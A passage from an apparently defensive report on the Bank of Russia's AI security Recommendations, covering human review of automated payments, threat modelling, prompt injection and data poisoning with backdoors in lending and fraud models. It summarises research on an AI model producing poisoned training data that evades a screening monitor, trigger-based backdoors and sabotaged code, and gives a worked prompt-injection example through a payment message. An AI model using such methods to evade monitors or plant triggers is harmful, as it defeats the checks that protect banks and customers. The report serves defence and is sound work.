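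The choice of participants probably explains part of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three more studies of experts on realistic tasks found the bias, but it was much weaker.

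This is encouraging for banks, whose reviewers know the work and can lose their jobs over it. But thirteen studies are not many, and expertise may help less with a queue of nearly identical payments than with a difficult medical case. Habits can also change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted to the recommendations of a risk-assessment tool at first and then drifted back. A bank that tests its reviewers only in the month after launch could easily misjudge how they work.

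### Time, information and authority

The Bank of Russia asks that the person checking have the power to change the result, but it doesn't ask for the other things that make a human check meaningful. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a fuller list in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Those institutions can use the checklist to assess themselves. It builds on an earlier EDPS report, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Russian banks don't have to follow either document, but most of the advice would work for them.

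The EDPS suggests a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during the review. It is uncertain how much time pressure matters. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, its effect on automation bias may depend on the task. A payments department has a simpler problem if it gives reviewers a fixed 30 seconds for every case. That is enough time to see that a pensioner has sent an unusually large sum to a new recipient, but not to telephone her and ask why, so reviewers can only guess at the difficult cases.

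The EDPS recommends showing the reviewer plain-language reasons and a confidence score. However, *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations made people rely on AI more, and reduced excessive reliance only when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task from scratch. A bank would do better to show facts the employee can verify, such as the customer's past payments and the age of the recipient's account, than a fluent paragraph on why the transfer looks normal.

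People rely on AI less if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. For payments, the system could show the employee the transaction, record their decision and only then reveal the model's recommendation. This takes longer, so a bank would probably reserve it for large sums. The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently check high-stakes decisions, including the withdrawal of funds, and that the institution have a procedure for settling disagreements.

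**Authority.** Under the EDPS checklist, an employee's job description states that he may override the system, and he can halt the whole system if he suspects a general fault, without fear of reprisal. Appendix 5 of the Recommendations advises institutions to define the powers of staff and to plan for an emergency stop of the AI, but it does not connect either point with human validation. A reviewer who notices the same strange error in twenty payments should be able to halt the system as well as correct each payment.

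Formal authority to override the AI may not be enough. In interviews after the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, the professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. If a bank judges its reviewers by the number of payments they clear, they will soon learn not to object, even if their job descriptions allow it.

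How a reviewer has to object also affects his authority in practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking for a written reason for agreement as well as disagreement. Approving then no longer takes less work than objecting, which was the problem Beck and colleagues found, but reviews take longer. Letting reviewers choose from a short list of reasons would be a reasonable compromise.

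A bank still needs to find out whether its reviewers catch errors, and the share of results they change is a poor guide. If they change almost nothing, the AI may be very good or the staff may be approving everything unread. The EDPS recommends planting artificial anomalies and recording how quickly and accurately staff respond. Suppose a bank adds 50 fake suspicious payments to the queue over a month, without moving any money, and reviewers stop 20 of them. The bank can then estimate that its reviewers catch roughly 40% of such cases, which is more useful to the bank than a laboratory result. Regular tests also give reviewers a reason to stay alert.

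The EDPS also recommends auditing a sample of past decisions, such as 10%. That may suit an office that decides a few hundred cases a month. At the bank with a million payments a day, auditing 10% of one day's payments would take 104 shifts, and a much smaller random sample would reveal a widespread fault just as reliably. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly, the EDPS says the institution should not put it into service until it has fixed the underlying faults.

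### The advantage of a lower rating

If a bank rates the risk of its payment system as "medium", paragraph 2.5 gives it no reason to employ any reviewers, and the Code's advice on staff control of high-risk AI doesn't apply. The bank is certain to save money immediately, and the lack of a check may never cause harm.

A payment system would normally score high on several of the Code's factors, so a low rating would be hard to justify honestly. But the Recommendations do not call for institutions to send their ratings to the Bank of Russia, so a supervisor may never see a dishonest one.

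The Recommendations also leave it unclear whether an institution should rate the risk before or after taking other precautions. A bank with strict transfer limits and good independent flags might reasonably rate its remaining risk as moderate. But the order of the steps suggests that the rating comes first, since institutions use it to draw up the threat model and only then choose their measures. On that reading, almost every automated payment system at a large bank would be rated high risk.

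A bank could also avoid the validation that the Bank of Russia recommends, because the recommendation applies only when the AI acts automatically. If an employee has to press a button before each batch of payments is sent, the bank can argue that the process is no longer automatic, even if the employee presses it without looking at the payments.

The dispute over confirmation makes these temptations stronger. A bank gains little from understating its risk if a high rating means one extra shift a day to review flagged payments. If it means a thousand extra shifts, the bank has a strong reason to rate its risk as moderate, and then nobody checks the payments at all. The Bank of Russia may have made honest ratings less likely by referring to confirmation without mentioning samples or flags.

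## How an institution works out which attacks matter

An institution cannot defend every model against every attack, and many attacks would not work on a given model. In Chapter 3 of the Recommendations, the Bank of Russia advises institutions to work out which attacks are realistic for each AI system, record them in a threat model, and use it to choose protections.

### The steps in Chapter 3

The institution starts from what it should already know:

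- the results of its risk assessment;
- the four stages of the model's life, from data preparation to operation;
- the possible attackers, both outside and inside the institution;
- the IT system around the model, including the ordinary threats to it.

It then takes these steps:

1. It decides which of eight threats specific to AI could occur. The Bank introduces the list with the word "including", so an institution can add its own.
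2. It works out how an attacker could carry out each threat. The Bank names eight methods, such as data poisoning and prompt injection.
3. It combines the attacker's possible moves into scenarios, using the tactics in Appendix 1.
4. It uses Appendix 2 to match the threats to stages of the model's life, and Appendix 3 to match them to protections.
5. It selects proportionate protections for each stage.
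6. It records the protections in the system's design and operating documents, and assesses whether they work.

The threat model should include the surrounding IT system because an attacker may not need to touch the AI. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) argue in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that traditional security models remain essential but do not fully capture the new routes of attack that AI opens.

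### FSTEC's threat-assessment method

The Bank refers institutions to an assessment method from the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), the agency that sets Russia's information-security requirements and certifies security tools. FSTEC's *Методика оценки угроз безопасности информации* (2021) covers government systems, systems that process personal data and significant parts of critical infrastructure, among others. Owners of other systems may choose whether to use it. Almost every bank processes personal data, so its security staff probably already know the method.

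Experts first identify the harm an attack could cause. FSTEC's example for a payments firm is the theft of money, with the financial and reputational losses that follow. They then list the components an attacker would have to reach to cause that harm, in this case the electronic messages that carry payment instructions. Finally, they work out who could reach those components and how.

Starting with harm is sensible because a team that starts with a list of attacks can easily spend weeks on a clever one that would do the bank almost no harm.

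For the third step, FSTEC lists thirteen types of attacker and four levels of capability. The types range from foreign intelligence services and criminal groups to cleaners and former employees. A type is relevant if its aims could lead to the harm identified in the first step. The experts should assume that attackers are highly motivated.

FSTEC counts any attacker with access rights to a system as an inside attacker, and one of its examples of such rights is access to a personal account on a website. A fraudster who opens an account at a bank and logs in to its app is therefore an inside attacker. A security department would overlook this fraudster if it took the Bank of Russia's advice on inside attackers to be only about employees.

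If a system runs on a cloud provider's infrastructure and the provider has not assessed the threats to it, or will not share the results, the method also requires the institution to assume that an attacker of the highest capability has already compromised that infrastructure.

Working out which attacks matter depends on expert judgement. To make the result less subjective, FSTEC recommends forming a group of experts, with IT staff and the main business departments taking part. *Проблемы оценки актуальности угроз безопасности информации* (Nikroshkin and Savenkova, 2025) examines the shortcomings of current methods for deciding which threats are relevant.

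### The eight threats

The Bank's list combines attacks on the data, the model and the inputs.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Methods the Bank links to it |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing the model | Alters an input so that the model reaches a wrong result | Adversarial attack, fuzzing |
| Poisoning of training data | Changes training or test data so that the model makes the mistakes he wants | Data poisoning, backdoor |
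| Disclosure of information about the model | Learns how the model is built or trained, through a leak or from its outputs | Fuzzing, data extraction, prompt injection |
| Theft of training data | Gets access to training or test data, possibly through the model's outputs | Fuzzing, data extraction, prompt injection |
| Modification of the model | Changes the model through hidden functions in the components used to build or run it | Backdoor, change to the training algorithm |
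| Denial of service | Slows or stops the model with manipulated inputs | Sponge attack, fuzzing |
| Manipulation of behaviour | Uses malicious requests to make the model act as he wants, for example by running unauthorised code | Prompt injection |
| Substitution of the model | Replaces the model with one he controls | Direct access to the model |

*Fuzzing* means feeding a model many varied inputs to find its weak points. The Bank notes that it may be a step towards a more harmful attack, which explains why it appears in four rows.

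In Appendix 2, the Bank marks two stages each for theft of training data, modification and substitution, and one for each of the other five threats. One stage is too few for disclosure, because an attacker can learn about a model by copying its documentation during development or by studying its answers once it is in use. Institutions should therefore treat the marks as a minimum.

### A fraud-detection model

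A hypothetical bank builds a model to detect fraudulent payments. Every month it trains the model on its own past payments, which staff have labelled honest or fraudulent. It uses one open-source component, a software library that turns raw payment records into the numbers the model takes as input. The model runs on the bank's own servers and scores each payment, and the bank holds those with high scores. Customers see only whether a payment went through.

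The worst harms are stolen money, leaked payment records and a halt to payments. To cause them, an attacker would need to reach the labelled payments, the library, the training program, the file containing the finished model, or the connection that carries the scores. The likely attackers are a gang with accounts at the bank, a stranger who puts malicious code into the library, a dishonest employee and an intruder in the bank's network.

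The bank can now go through the eight threats. The stages below are those at which this bank is exposed, and they may differ from the stages marked in Appendix 2.

| Threat | Is it live? | Stage | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing the model | Yes | Operation | The gang, which varies sums and recipients until payments pass |
| Poisoning of training data | Yes | Data preparation | The gang, whose own payments enter the next month's data; an employee who changes labels |
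| Disclosure of information about the model | Yes | Development, operation | An employee who copies the documentation; the gang, through test payments |
| Theft of training data | Yes | Data preparation, training and testing | An employee or an intruder |
| Modification of the model | Yes | Development, training and testing | The stranger, through the library; an employee |
| Denial of service | Slightly | Operation | Anyone able to send a flood of payments |
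| Manipulation of behaviour | No | None | Nobody at present |
| Substitution of the model | Yes | Operation | An administrator or an intruder with access to the server |

Denial of service is only a slight threat because the model does about the same amount of calculation for every payment, so an attacker cannot send one that takes unusually long to process. An attacker could still flood the model with payments, but that is an ordinary cyberattack and the bank should have defences against it. Manipulation of behaviour does not apply because the model takes numbers as input and has no instructions for a malicious request to override.

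FSTEC warns that foreign intelligence services and terrorist groups may recruit insiders, and tells experts to assess the combined capabilities of everyone involved. The gang is more likely than either to recruit someone at this bank. If it bribes one data scientist, it no longer has to guess which payments will pass.

### From threats to protections

Ruling out manipulation of behaviour would not shorten the bank's list of protections. The Bank of Russia lists four against this threat: checking inputs and outputs for anomalies, logging them, monitoring the model's normal performance, and penetration testing. It lists the same four against disclosure of information about the model, which the bank still faces. Staff would, however, know not to spend time looking for malicious prompts.

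Appendix 3 also has a gap in its measures against model substitution. The simplest way to detect a substituted model is to compute a short code, called a hash, from the approved model file and compare it with the hash of the file on the server. If anyone has replaced the file, the hashes will differ. The Bank recommends such integrity checks against modification of the model, but its row on substitution lists only logging, monitoring and digital marks. A bank that followed the table row by row could therefore miss the hash check.

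FSTEC's method helps a bank decide whether a threat is relevant, but to make its protection proportionate, the bank must also estimate how much each threat matters. If the gang gets 30 payments a month past the model, at an average of 50,000 roubles each, the loss is 18 million roubles a year. If there is also a 1% chance each year that someone compromises the library, at a cost of 600 million roubles, the expected loss from that is 6 million roubles a year.

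| Protection | Cost per year | Expected loss it prevents, if it halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| New defence against bypassing | 10 million roubles | 9 million roubles |
| Checking each new version of the library | 0.3 million roubles | 3 million roubles |

The bank should start with the library, even though bypassing costs it three times as much. The 1% chance is the weak point in this calculation because it is a guess. If the true chance were 0.05%, the check would prevent a loss of only 150,000 roubles a year, which is less than the check costs.

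### The six tactics

A threat model should also describe how an attack could unfold. In Appendix 1, the Bank sorts attackers' techniques into six tactics, based on what the attacker is trying to achieve. The last column applies these tactics to an attack through the library.

| Tactic | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gathering information | Finding out what the AI system consists of and where it is weak | The attacker reads code that a developer at the bank has posted publicly and finds the library's name |
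| 2. Gaining initial access | Getting into one of the system's components | He adds malicious code to a new version of the library |
| 3. Introducing and running malicious software | Getting his own code or data to work inside the system | The bank installs the new version |
| 4. Keeping access | Making sure that he can return | The code alters the training program, so every month's model contains a backdoor |
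| 5. Collecting and removing information | Taking data he can use for this attack or another | The code sends him a sample of payment records |
| 6. Causing damage | Using or disrupting the system to harmful effect | A gang moves stolen money in payments that the backdoor lets through |

Writing out the sequence shows the bank where it could interrupt the attack. For example, it could inspect the library before installing it, or block the training server from sending data to the internet. An attacker may skip some tactics. The gang that varies its payments until they pass needs only the first and last tactics.

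The tactics come from ordinary cybersecurity and do not always suit AI. For example, the Bank lists changes to training data under the third tactic, which concerns malicious software, as well as under the second. But false labels on past payments are not software, so a team looking for suspicious programs would not find them.

### Other Russian catalogues

FSTEC keeps a public database of threats and software vulnerabilities, which is the first source for any threat model under its method. On 23 December 2025 it added AI risks for the first time, according to www1.ru (2025). The entries cover models, training data, retrieval-augmented generation (in which a model looks up documents before it answers) and LoRA adapters (small add-ons that change how a large model behaves). The routes of attack include weaknesses in AI software frameworks, changes to a model's standing instructions or an AI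 agent's settings, and attempts to use up a service's request quota.

FSTEC told Rossiyskaya Gazeta for *Какие уязвимости возникают из-за внедрения ИИ* (2026) that by September 2026 the database had a separate section on AI risks, describing the threats and how attackers could carry them out. The Bank does not mention these entries in Chapter 3, although FSTEC first published them six months before the Recommendations came out. An institution that follows FSTEC's method will still find them.

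Other organisations have longer lists of threats. In July 2026 Sberbank published an updated threat model with 37 threats and 51 ways of carrying them out, CNews reported in *Сбербанк открыл доступ к собственной обновленной модели угроз* (2026). For each threat, Sberbank lists the possible consequences, the components affected and the relevant stages of the life cycle. In *Безопасность искусственного интеллекта* (2025), a presentation for the digital development ministry, A. M. Shoitov described a table of 61 threats and 141 solutions from a Russian research consortium on AI security.

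These totals are a poor measure of coverage. The Bank counts poisoning as one threat but describes four ways to do it: changing labels, changing other data, adding data and deleting it. Another author could count these as four threats. Sberbank's list is still probably more useful to a large bank, because its detail helps staff connect a threat to a particular component. A small insurer with one purchased chatbot might never get through 37 threats, so it would do better to start with the Bank's eight.

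### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a free knowledge base of attacks on AI. Like the Bank's Appendix 1, ATLAS divides tactics into techniques, but it is much larger and changes often. In autumn 2025 version 5.0.0 had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies for November's version 5.1.0. MITRE has expanded ATLAS since then, and in May 2026 its centre for research on defence, MITRE CTID, announced further techniques, protections and case studies.

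All six of the Bank's tactics have counterparts in ATLAS. They also match, almost word for word, six of the ten tactics in FSTEC's method. The Bank left out the other four: controlling malicious software after planting it, gaining higher privileges, avoiding detection, and spreading to neighbouring systems. These matter for the fraud model because an intruder who gets into an office computer has to gain privileges and move through the network before he can replace the model, which gives the institution time to catch him. An institution that uses FSTEC's full method will cover these steps, but one that works from Appendix 1 alone will not.

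The Bank of Russia also has nothing like ATLAS's grades of evidence, and it presents every technique as something an attacker "has the ability" to do. In ATLAS, MITRE grades each technique by the strength of the evidence that it works, and "feasible" means that it has worked in a research or academic setting. With such grades, the bank in the example could give less weight to an attack known only from a laboratory than to one that criminals already use.

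### The OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community of security specialists, ranks the ten most serious risks to applications built on large language models. The latest edition is dated 3 August 2026, seven weeks after the Recommendations, and is based partly on thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). The order below comes from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

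| OWASP risk | Closest match in the Recommendations |
|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Manipulation of behaviour |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Theft of training data, in part |
| 3. Excessive agency | No threat; Appendix 5 advises minimal access rights for users and staff |
| 4. Supply chain | No separate threat; a technique in Appendix 1 and the subject of Chapter 5 |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | Poisoning; modification of the model |
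| 6. Unbounded consumption | Denial of service |
| 7. Misinformation | No threat; hallucinations are among the risks in Chapter 2 |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Disclosure of information about the model, in part |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | None |
| 10. Improper output handling | No threat; checks on outputs are among the protections |

The ninth risk concerns the stores of text that a model searches before answering. Many chatbots depend on such stores, but the Bank's list includes no threat to them. OWASP designed its list for language models, however, so it is of little use for the fraud model. The Bank's eight threats fit that model better because its main danger is a payment disguised to look legitimate.

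The most important omission is excessive agency, which means that an AI system can do more than its task requires. For example, an assistant that only needs to read payment records may also be able to send money. In OWASP's announcement of the list, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said that this is where expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. Zenity supports the project and stands to gain from concern about AI agents, but he gives sound advice in saying that institutions should limit what an agent can reach because someone will eventually fool it. The Bank's advice on minimal rights covers people who use or run an AI system, and an institution should apply the same principle to the system itself.

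### What goes out of date

A fixed list gives a small institution a place to start and keeps a large one from forgetting threats that get less attention. It also lets a bank and its supplier use the same names for threats. The Bank of Russia's eight threats should stay relevant for a fairly long time because they are so general; people will still be able to steal data and replace models in ten years.

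The techniques and protections will go out of date faster. MITRE's ATLAS gained 18 techniques, an increase of 27%, between versions 5.0.0 and 5.1.0. Some of that growth comes from more careful cataloguing, but a list from the start of 2025 would still lack much of what MITRE now records about AI agents. The Bank of Russia has set no date for revising its appendices.

Weaknesses in particular software change faster still. Kirill Levkin of the Russian technology group Softline told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that attackers now often exploit a weakness within days of its publication, while companies can take weeks or months to install the update. Softline has a commercial interest in such warnings, but the bank in the example does face this problem. It can't learn from a general catalogue that this week's version of its library is unsafe. It needs an up-to-date record of the components it uses and someone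 to check them against vulnerability databases, as the Bank of Russia recommends in Appendix 4.

To keep the threat model current, FSTEC says an institution should revise it when the rules change, when the system or its working conditions change in a way that affects the threats, when tests reveal a new threat or scenario, or when FSTEC adds threats to its database. Revising the model after database updates lets an institution keep up with new attacks on AI even if the Bank never updates its own list.

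A change in the system can be easy to overlook. Suppose the bank adds a language model that summarises suspicious payments for the employees who review them. The summary draws on the message that the sender writes with each payment. A fraudster could use that message to instruct the language model to describe the payment as a routine transfer between relatives. Manipulation of behaviour is now a relevant threat, although nobody has changed the fraud model. If the language model can also release payments, the fraudster may not have to deceive an employee. The bank should therefore revise its threat model before it puts the language model into service.

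## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

Training fits a model to its data, so anyone who can change the data can change the model without touching the bank's software. For example, a small lender might have records of 20 past loans. Ten borrowers had been in their jobs for more than a year, and one of them defaulted. The other ten had started work more recently, and five defaulted. The lender's model calculates each group's default rate and approves applicants from any group with a rate below 20%. It therefore accepts longer-serving workers (10%) and rejects newer ones (50%).

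An attacker who wants the lender to approve new workers can use any of the four kinds of data poisoning that the Bank of Russia describes.

| What the attacker does | Defaults among new workers | Rate | Records in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 in 10 | 50% | 20 |
| Relabels four of the defaults as repaid | 1 in 10 | 10% | 20 |
| Changes the job start dates of four defaulters, so that they count as long-serving | 1 in 6 | 17% | 20 |
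| Adds 16 invented new workers who repaid | 5 in 26 | 19% | 36 |
| Deletes four of the defaults | 1 in 6 | 17% | 16 |

In each case the model now approves new workers, although half of them will default. The changed dates also give the long-serving group five defaults in 14, or 36%, so the lender turns away its best customers too. Counting the records would reveal additions or deletions, but not edits.

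A real bank has many thousands of records, so an attacker would have to change more of them, but he can focus on the kind of borrower he cares about. He can also spread the changes over time. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, cites research in which manipulated records enter over several rounds of retraining and gradually shift a credit or fraud model.

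### Backdoors and tampered training

All four changes make the model worse for a whole group of borrowers, and the lender will eventually notice the losses. A backdoor is harder to notice because it affects only inputs that contain a trigger. Suppose the attacker adds records of five new workers who each borrowed exactly 137,411 roubles and repaid. A model that also considers loan size may learn that this sum is safe. It still refuses other new workers, whose default rate remains five in ten, but it approves the attacker's friends when they ask for 137,411 roubles.

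*Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) also gives the example of a dishonest loan applicant. The researchers planted backdoors in neural networks that process tables of data, and the triggers worked almost every time. Financial firms often prefer decision trees, which reach a result through a series of simple questions, but these are vulnerable too. *CatBack* (2025) tested XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. With 1% of the training rows poisoned, the trigger worked in 94% to 99% of cases on two of the data sets. Accuracy on ordinary cases was about 85% and hardly changed when the researchers poisoned 10% of the rows.

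Someone who tampers with the training algorithm leaves the data unchanged. For example, he could edit the lender's training program so that each default by a new worker counts as only a fifth of a default. The five defaults then count as one, against five repaid loans, so the default rate is one in six, or 17%. The model approves new workers, and every check of the data finds nothing wrong. The fault returns each time the lender trains a model with that program, even on new data. Poisoned records, by contrast, do no more harm once the lender has removed them and trained a new model from scratch.

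### Checking the data

The first measure in Appendix 4 is to check and clean the data just before training. The Bank recommends tracing where the data came from, checking the labels, structure and format, correcting or removing what is wrong, and then checking again.

This works well for loans because the lender can compare the labels with the borrowers' repayment accounts, which will reveal the four relabelled defaults. It can find the changed dates by checking the original applications. Invented borrowers will have no account, and deleted ones will have an account but no training record. Fraud data is harder to check because the label often depends on whether a customer complained. If a gang makes payments between its own accounts and nobody disputes them, the payments are genuine and correctly formatted, and nothing in the bank's files contradicts the label "honest".

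*Integrity checks* compare the data with the version that the institution approved, for example by means of a hash. They reveal a change to even one label after approval, but not poisoning that was already present. An intruder who can replace both the file and the stored hash will also get past the check, so a digital signature, which cannot be forged without a secret key, is safer. CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025) lists digital signatures and tracking the origin of data among the main recommendations of the American guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (May 2025). The Bank of Russia does not specify a method for checking data sets.

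*Change records* show who changed the data, when and how, and let the lender restore an earlier version, but they don't show whether a change was right. A data scientist may correct hundreds of labels a month for good reasons, and four dishonest corrections will look much like the others. The lender could have a second employee review every change from "defaulted" to "repaid", since those are the changes an attacker would most want to make.

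### Text that passes screening

An institution that trains a chatbot has a harder job, because it cannot check conversations against repayment records. Developers often use another AI model to screen such data for harmful content. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested how reliable this screening is. They had a Claude model produce training examples meant to make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would behave in harmful ways its developers did not want. The examples also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly through fiction and role-play.

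The test deliberately favoured the attacker, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. An outsider who cannot see a bank's screening tool would find it harder to get past. The result is still a good reason to keep the tool's details secret and to limit how often a data supplier can resubmit a rejected dataset.

Screeners that read one example at a time may miss some harmful data. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), models gave unsafe or discriminatory answers after training on examples that were acceptable in their original context. A more promising approach is to predict how a data set will affect a model, and *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter that does this. The researchers applied it to a public set of conversations that had passed OpenAI's filter, trained GPT-4.1 on the resulting data and measured the model's misalignment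 with an automated audit.

| Treatment of the data | Increase in misalignment score |
|---|---|
| No filtering | 0.13 |
| Ordinary AI classifier | 0.12 |
| Filter based on predictions | 0.09 |
| Removing half the data at random | 0.21 |

The new filter prevented roughly a third of the increase, which is useful but far from a solution.

### Checking the code and the model

The Bank advises institutions to analyse the vulnerabilities of every component they use at any stage of the model's life. This includes examining the code, running scanners, and searching FSTEC's database and other catalogues of known weaknesses. Searching these catalogues will find a library already reported as unsafe, but not sabotage that nobody has reported. The edit that reduces a default to a fifth of its weight may take one line of code, and it could pass for a normal adjustment because developers often give some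 records more weight than others.

Even careful code review can miss sabotage. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of new research, describes a test on 11 sets of AI research programs that contained sabotage. The best AI auditor scored 0.77 at telling sabotaged code from unsabotaged code, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People with AI assistance did slightly worse. These results are from April 2026, and newer models may do better.

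The Bank also recommends recording all changes to the code and its documentation. For the tampered training program, this record is probably more useful than a scanner, since it would show which employee added the line and when. The record helps most if a colleague has to approve each change before it takes effect.

Cryptographic protection of the model and code works like the integrity check on the data. The institution signs the approved model file, and the server loads only files with a valid signature. This stops an intruder from replacing or editing the model later without being detected. But if the institution trained the model on poisoned data, the file it signs will already contain the backdoor. Analysing the code will not reveal the backdoor either, because it lies in the model's numerical parameters.

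### Ensembles

The Bank recommends using ensembles, which combine several models and average their results, to make AI systems more resistant to poisoned training data. It advises using different types of model or different training settings so that the models do not all make the same mistakes.

The evidence differs by kind of poisoning. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), researchers mislabeled up to 20% of a set of handwritten digits. Logistic regression, a simple model that many banks use for credit scoring, lost seven percentage points of accuracy. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost at most 0.75 points.

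The order reversed when researchers aimed a false record at one particular case. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a single such record changed the prediction in 98.7% of attempts against a random forest, 52% against CatBoost (another ensemble of trees) and only 1.8% against logistic regression. These percentages may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers chose data sets on which a different kind of model did well, but the gap is large enough to matter.

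A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Scattered errors in the training data push different trees in different directions, so averaging largely cancels them out. A false record that closely resembles one applicant pushes most of the trees in the same direction when they assess that applicant. A random forest therefore helps protect a lender against random mistakes in its data, but the lender should not rely on it to stop a bribed employee from planting a false record to get a friend's loan approved.

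The lender could improve on the Bank's advice by training each member of the ensemble on a separate part of the data. If 11 models vote on each application, three poisoned records can affect at most three of them. But each model then learns from only an eleventh of the data, and an attacker who can add several hundred records will still reach them all.

### Testing until the poisoning is gone

The Bank recommends testing a model for poisoning immediately after training. The test data should differ from the training data, and the institution should store it separately under its own access controls. If the test reveals poisoning, the institution should clean the training data, or mix in verified data if cleaning is impossible. It should then retest and repeat the process until it detects no poisoning.

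This is sensible for the poisoning in the first table. The tampered model approves new workers, but half of the new workers in untampered test data default, so the error is obvious. However, the test data has to come from an independent source. If the lender splits its records into training and test data after the attacker has added his 16 invented borrowers, some of them will end up in the test data and make the bad model look good, even if the two sets are stored separately.

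Overall accuracy can also hide serious harm to a small group. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), researchers changed 48 labels, or 0.5% of the training data, so that a model would mistake trucks for cars. The model mislabeled about 96% of trucks this way, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the examples, so getting every truck wrong could lower overall accuracy by at most about three percentage points.

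Loan defaults are often just as rare. If 300 borrowers in a test set of 10,000 defaulted, and poisoning stops the model from recognising 200 of them, accuracy falls by only two percentage points. If the bank loses 60,000 roubles per default, those 200 loans would cost it 12 million. A bank should therefore measure accuracy separately for borrowers who defaulted and for each important group of applicants.

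Backdoors are a more basic problem for the Bank's test. In Appendix 1, the Bank describes a model with a backdoor as one that behaves as expected under standard conditions, and a test on separate, unpoisoned data is such a condition. Suppose a backdoor makes a model approve any loan for exactly 137,411 roubles. If loans could be for any whole number of roubles up to a million, and all sums were equally common, 10,000 test loans would have about a 1% chance of including one for that sum. Even then, one unexpected approval among 10,000 results would hardly stand out.

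Researchers can measure a backdoor's effect because they know the trigger. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) added the trigger to malicious cases and counted how many the model then accepted as benign. It measured accuracy on ordinary cases separately. A bank that does not know the trigger can measure only accuracy on ordinary cases, which an effective backdoor leaves almost unchanged.

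The advice to repeat the test until it finds nothing makes a poisoned model more likely to pass. Suppose a test detects a certain kind of poisoning 60% of the time, and cleaning the data does not remove the poisoning. The model has a 40% chance of passing the first round. If the rounds are independent, it has a 92% chance of passing within five rounds, and testing stops as soon as it passes. An institution would do better to reject the data after one positive result until somebody has found the cause.

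Testing is more useful when it goes beyond normal cases. For a model with a few dozen inputs, a bank can take 100 past applicants, change the loan to every whole-rouble amount up to a million, and look for isolated jumps in the score. At 100,000 applications a second, a computer can finish these 100 million calculations in about 17 minutes. If the trigger is a combination of two such numbers, the same computer would need almost four months for a single applicant. For a language model, an exhaustive search is impossible because the trigger could be any phrase.

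Investigators can still catch a model that misbehaves openly. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent correctly identified three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not accuse either of two harmless ones. Five models are a small sample, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger.

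### Mixing in clean data

Adding verified data counters poisoning that shifts an average. After the attacker relabelled four defaults, the lender's records showed one default among ten new workers. If the lender adds verified records for 90 more new workers, 45 of whom defaulted, the total becomes 46 defaults among 100 workers, and the model correctly refuses new workers again.

The same 90 records do nothing about the backdoor. None of those borrowers took out a loan of 137,411 roubles, so the data for that sum still consists of five repaid loans and no defaults. Dilution lowers the share of poisoned records but leaves their number the same:

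| Verified records added | Total | Poisoned records | Share poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 99,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |

Experiments can test whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment so far in which language models were trained from scratch. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make it produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

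A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The poison was more than twenty times as diluted in the largest model but worked about equally well.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where an existing model is trained further on a smaller data set. Fine-tuning is much closer to what a bank might do. The researchers fine-tuned a model with eight billion parameters to answer harmful requests when they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on the backdoor. Without the trigger, the poisoned models behaved normally, and they did about as well on standard tests as unpoisoned ones.

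These results favour cleaning over dilution, even when the cleaning is incomplete. Removing 150 of 250 poisoned documents might leave too few for the attack to work, while adding millions of clean documents would leave all 250 in place. The threshold will differ for other models and other kinds of backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that normally follows.

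### When clean data strengthens the poison

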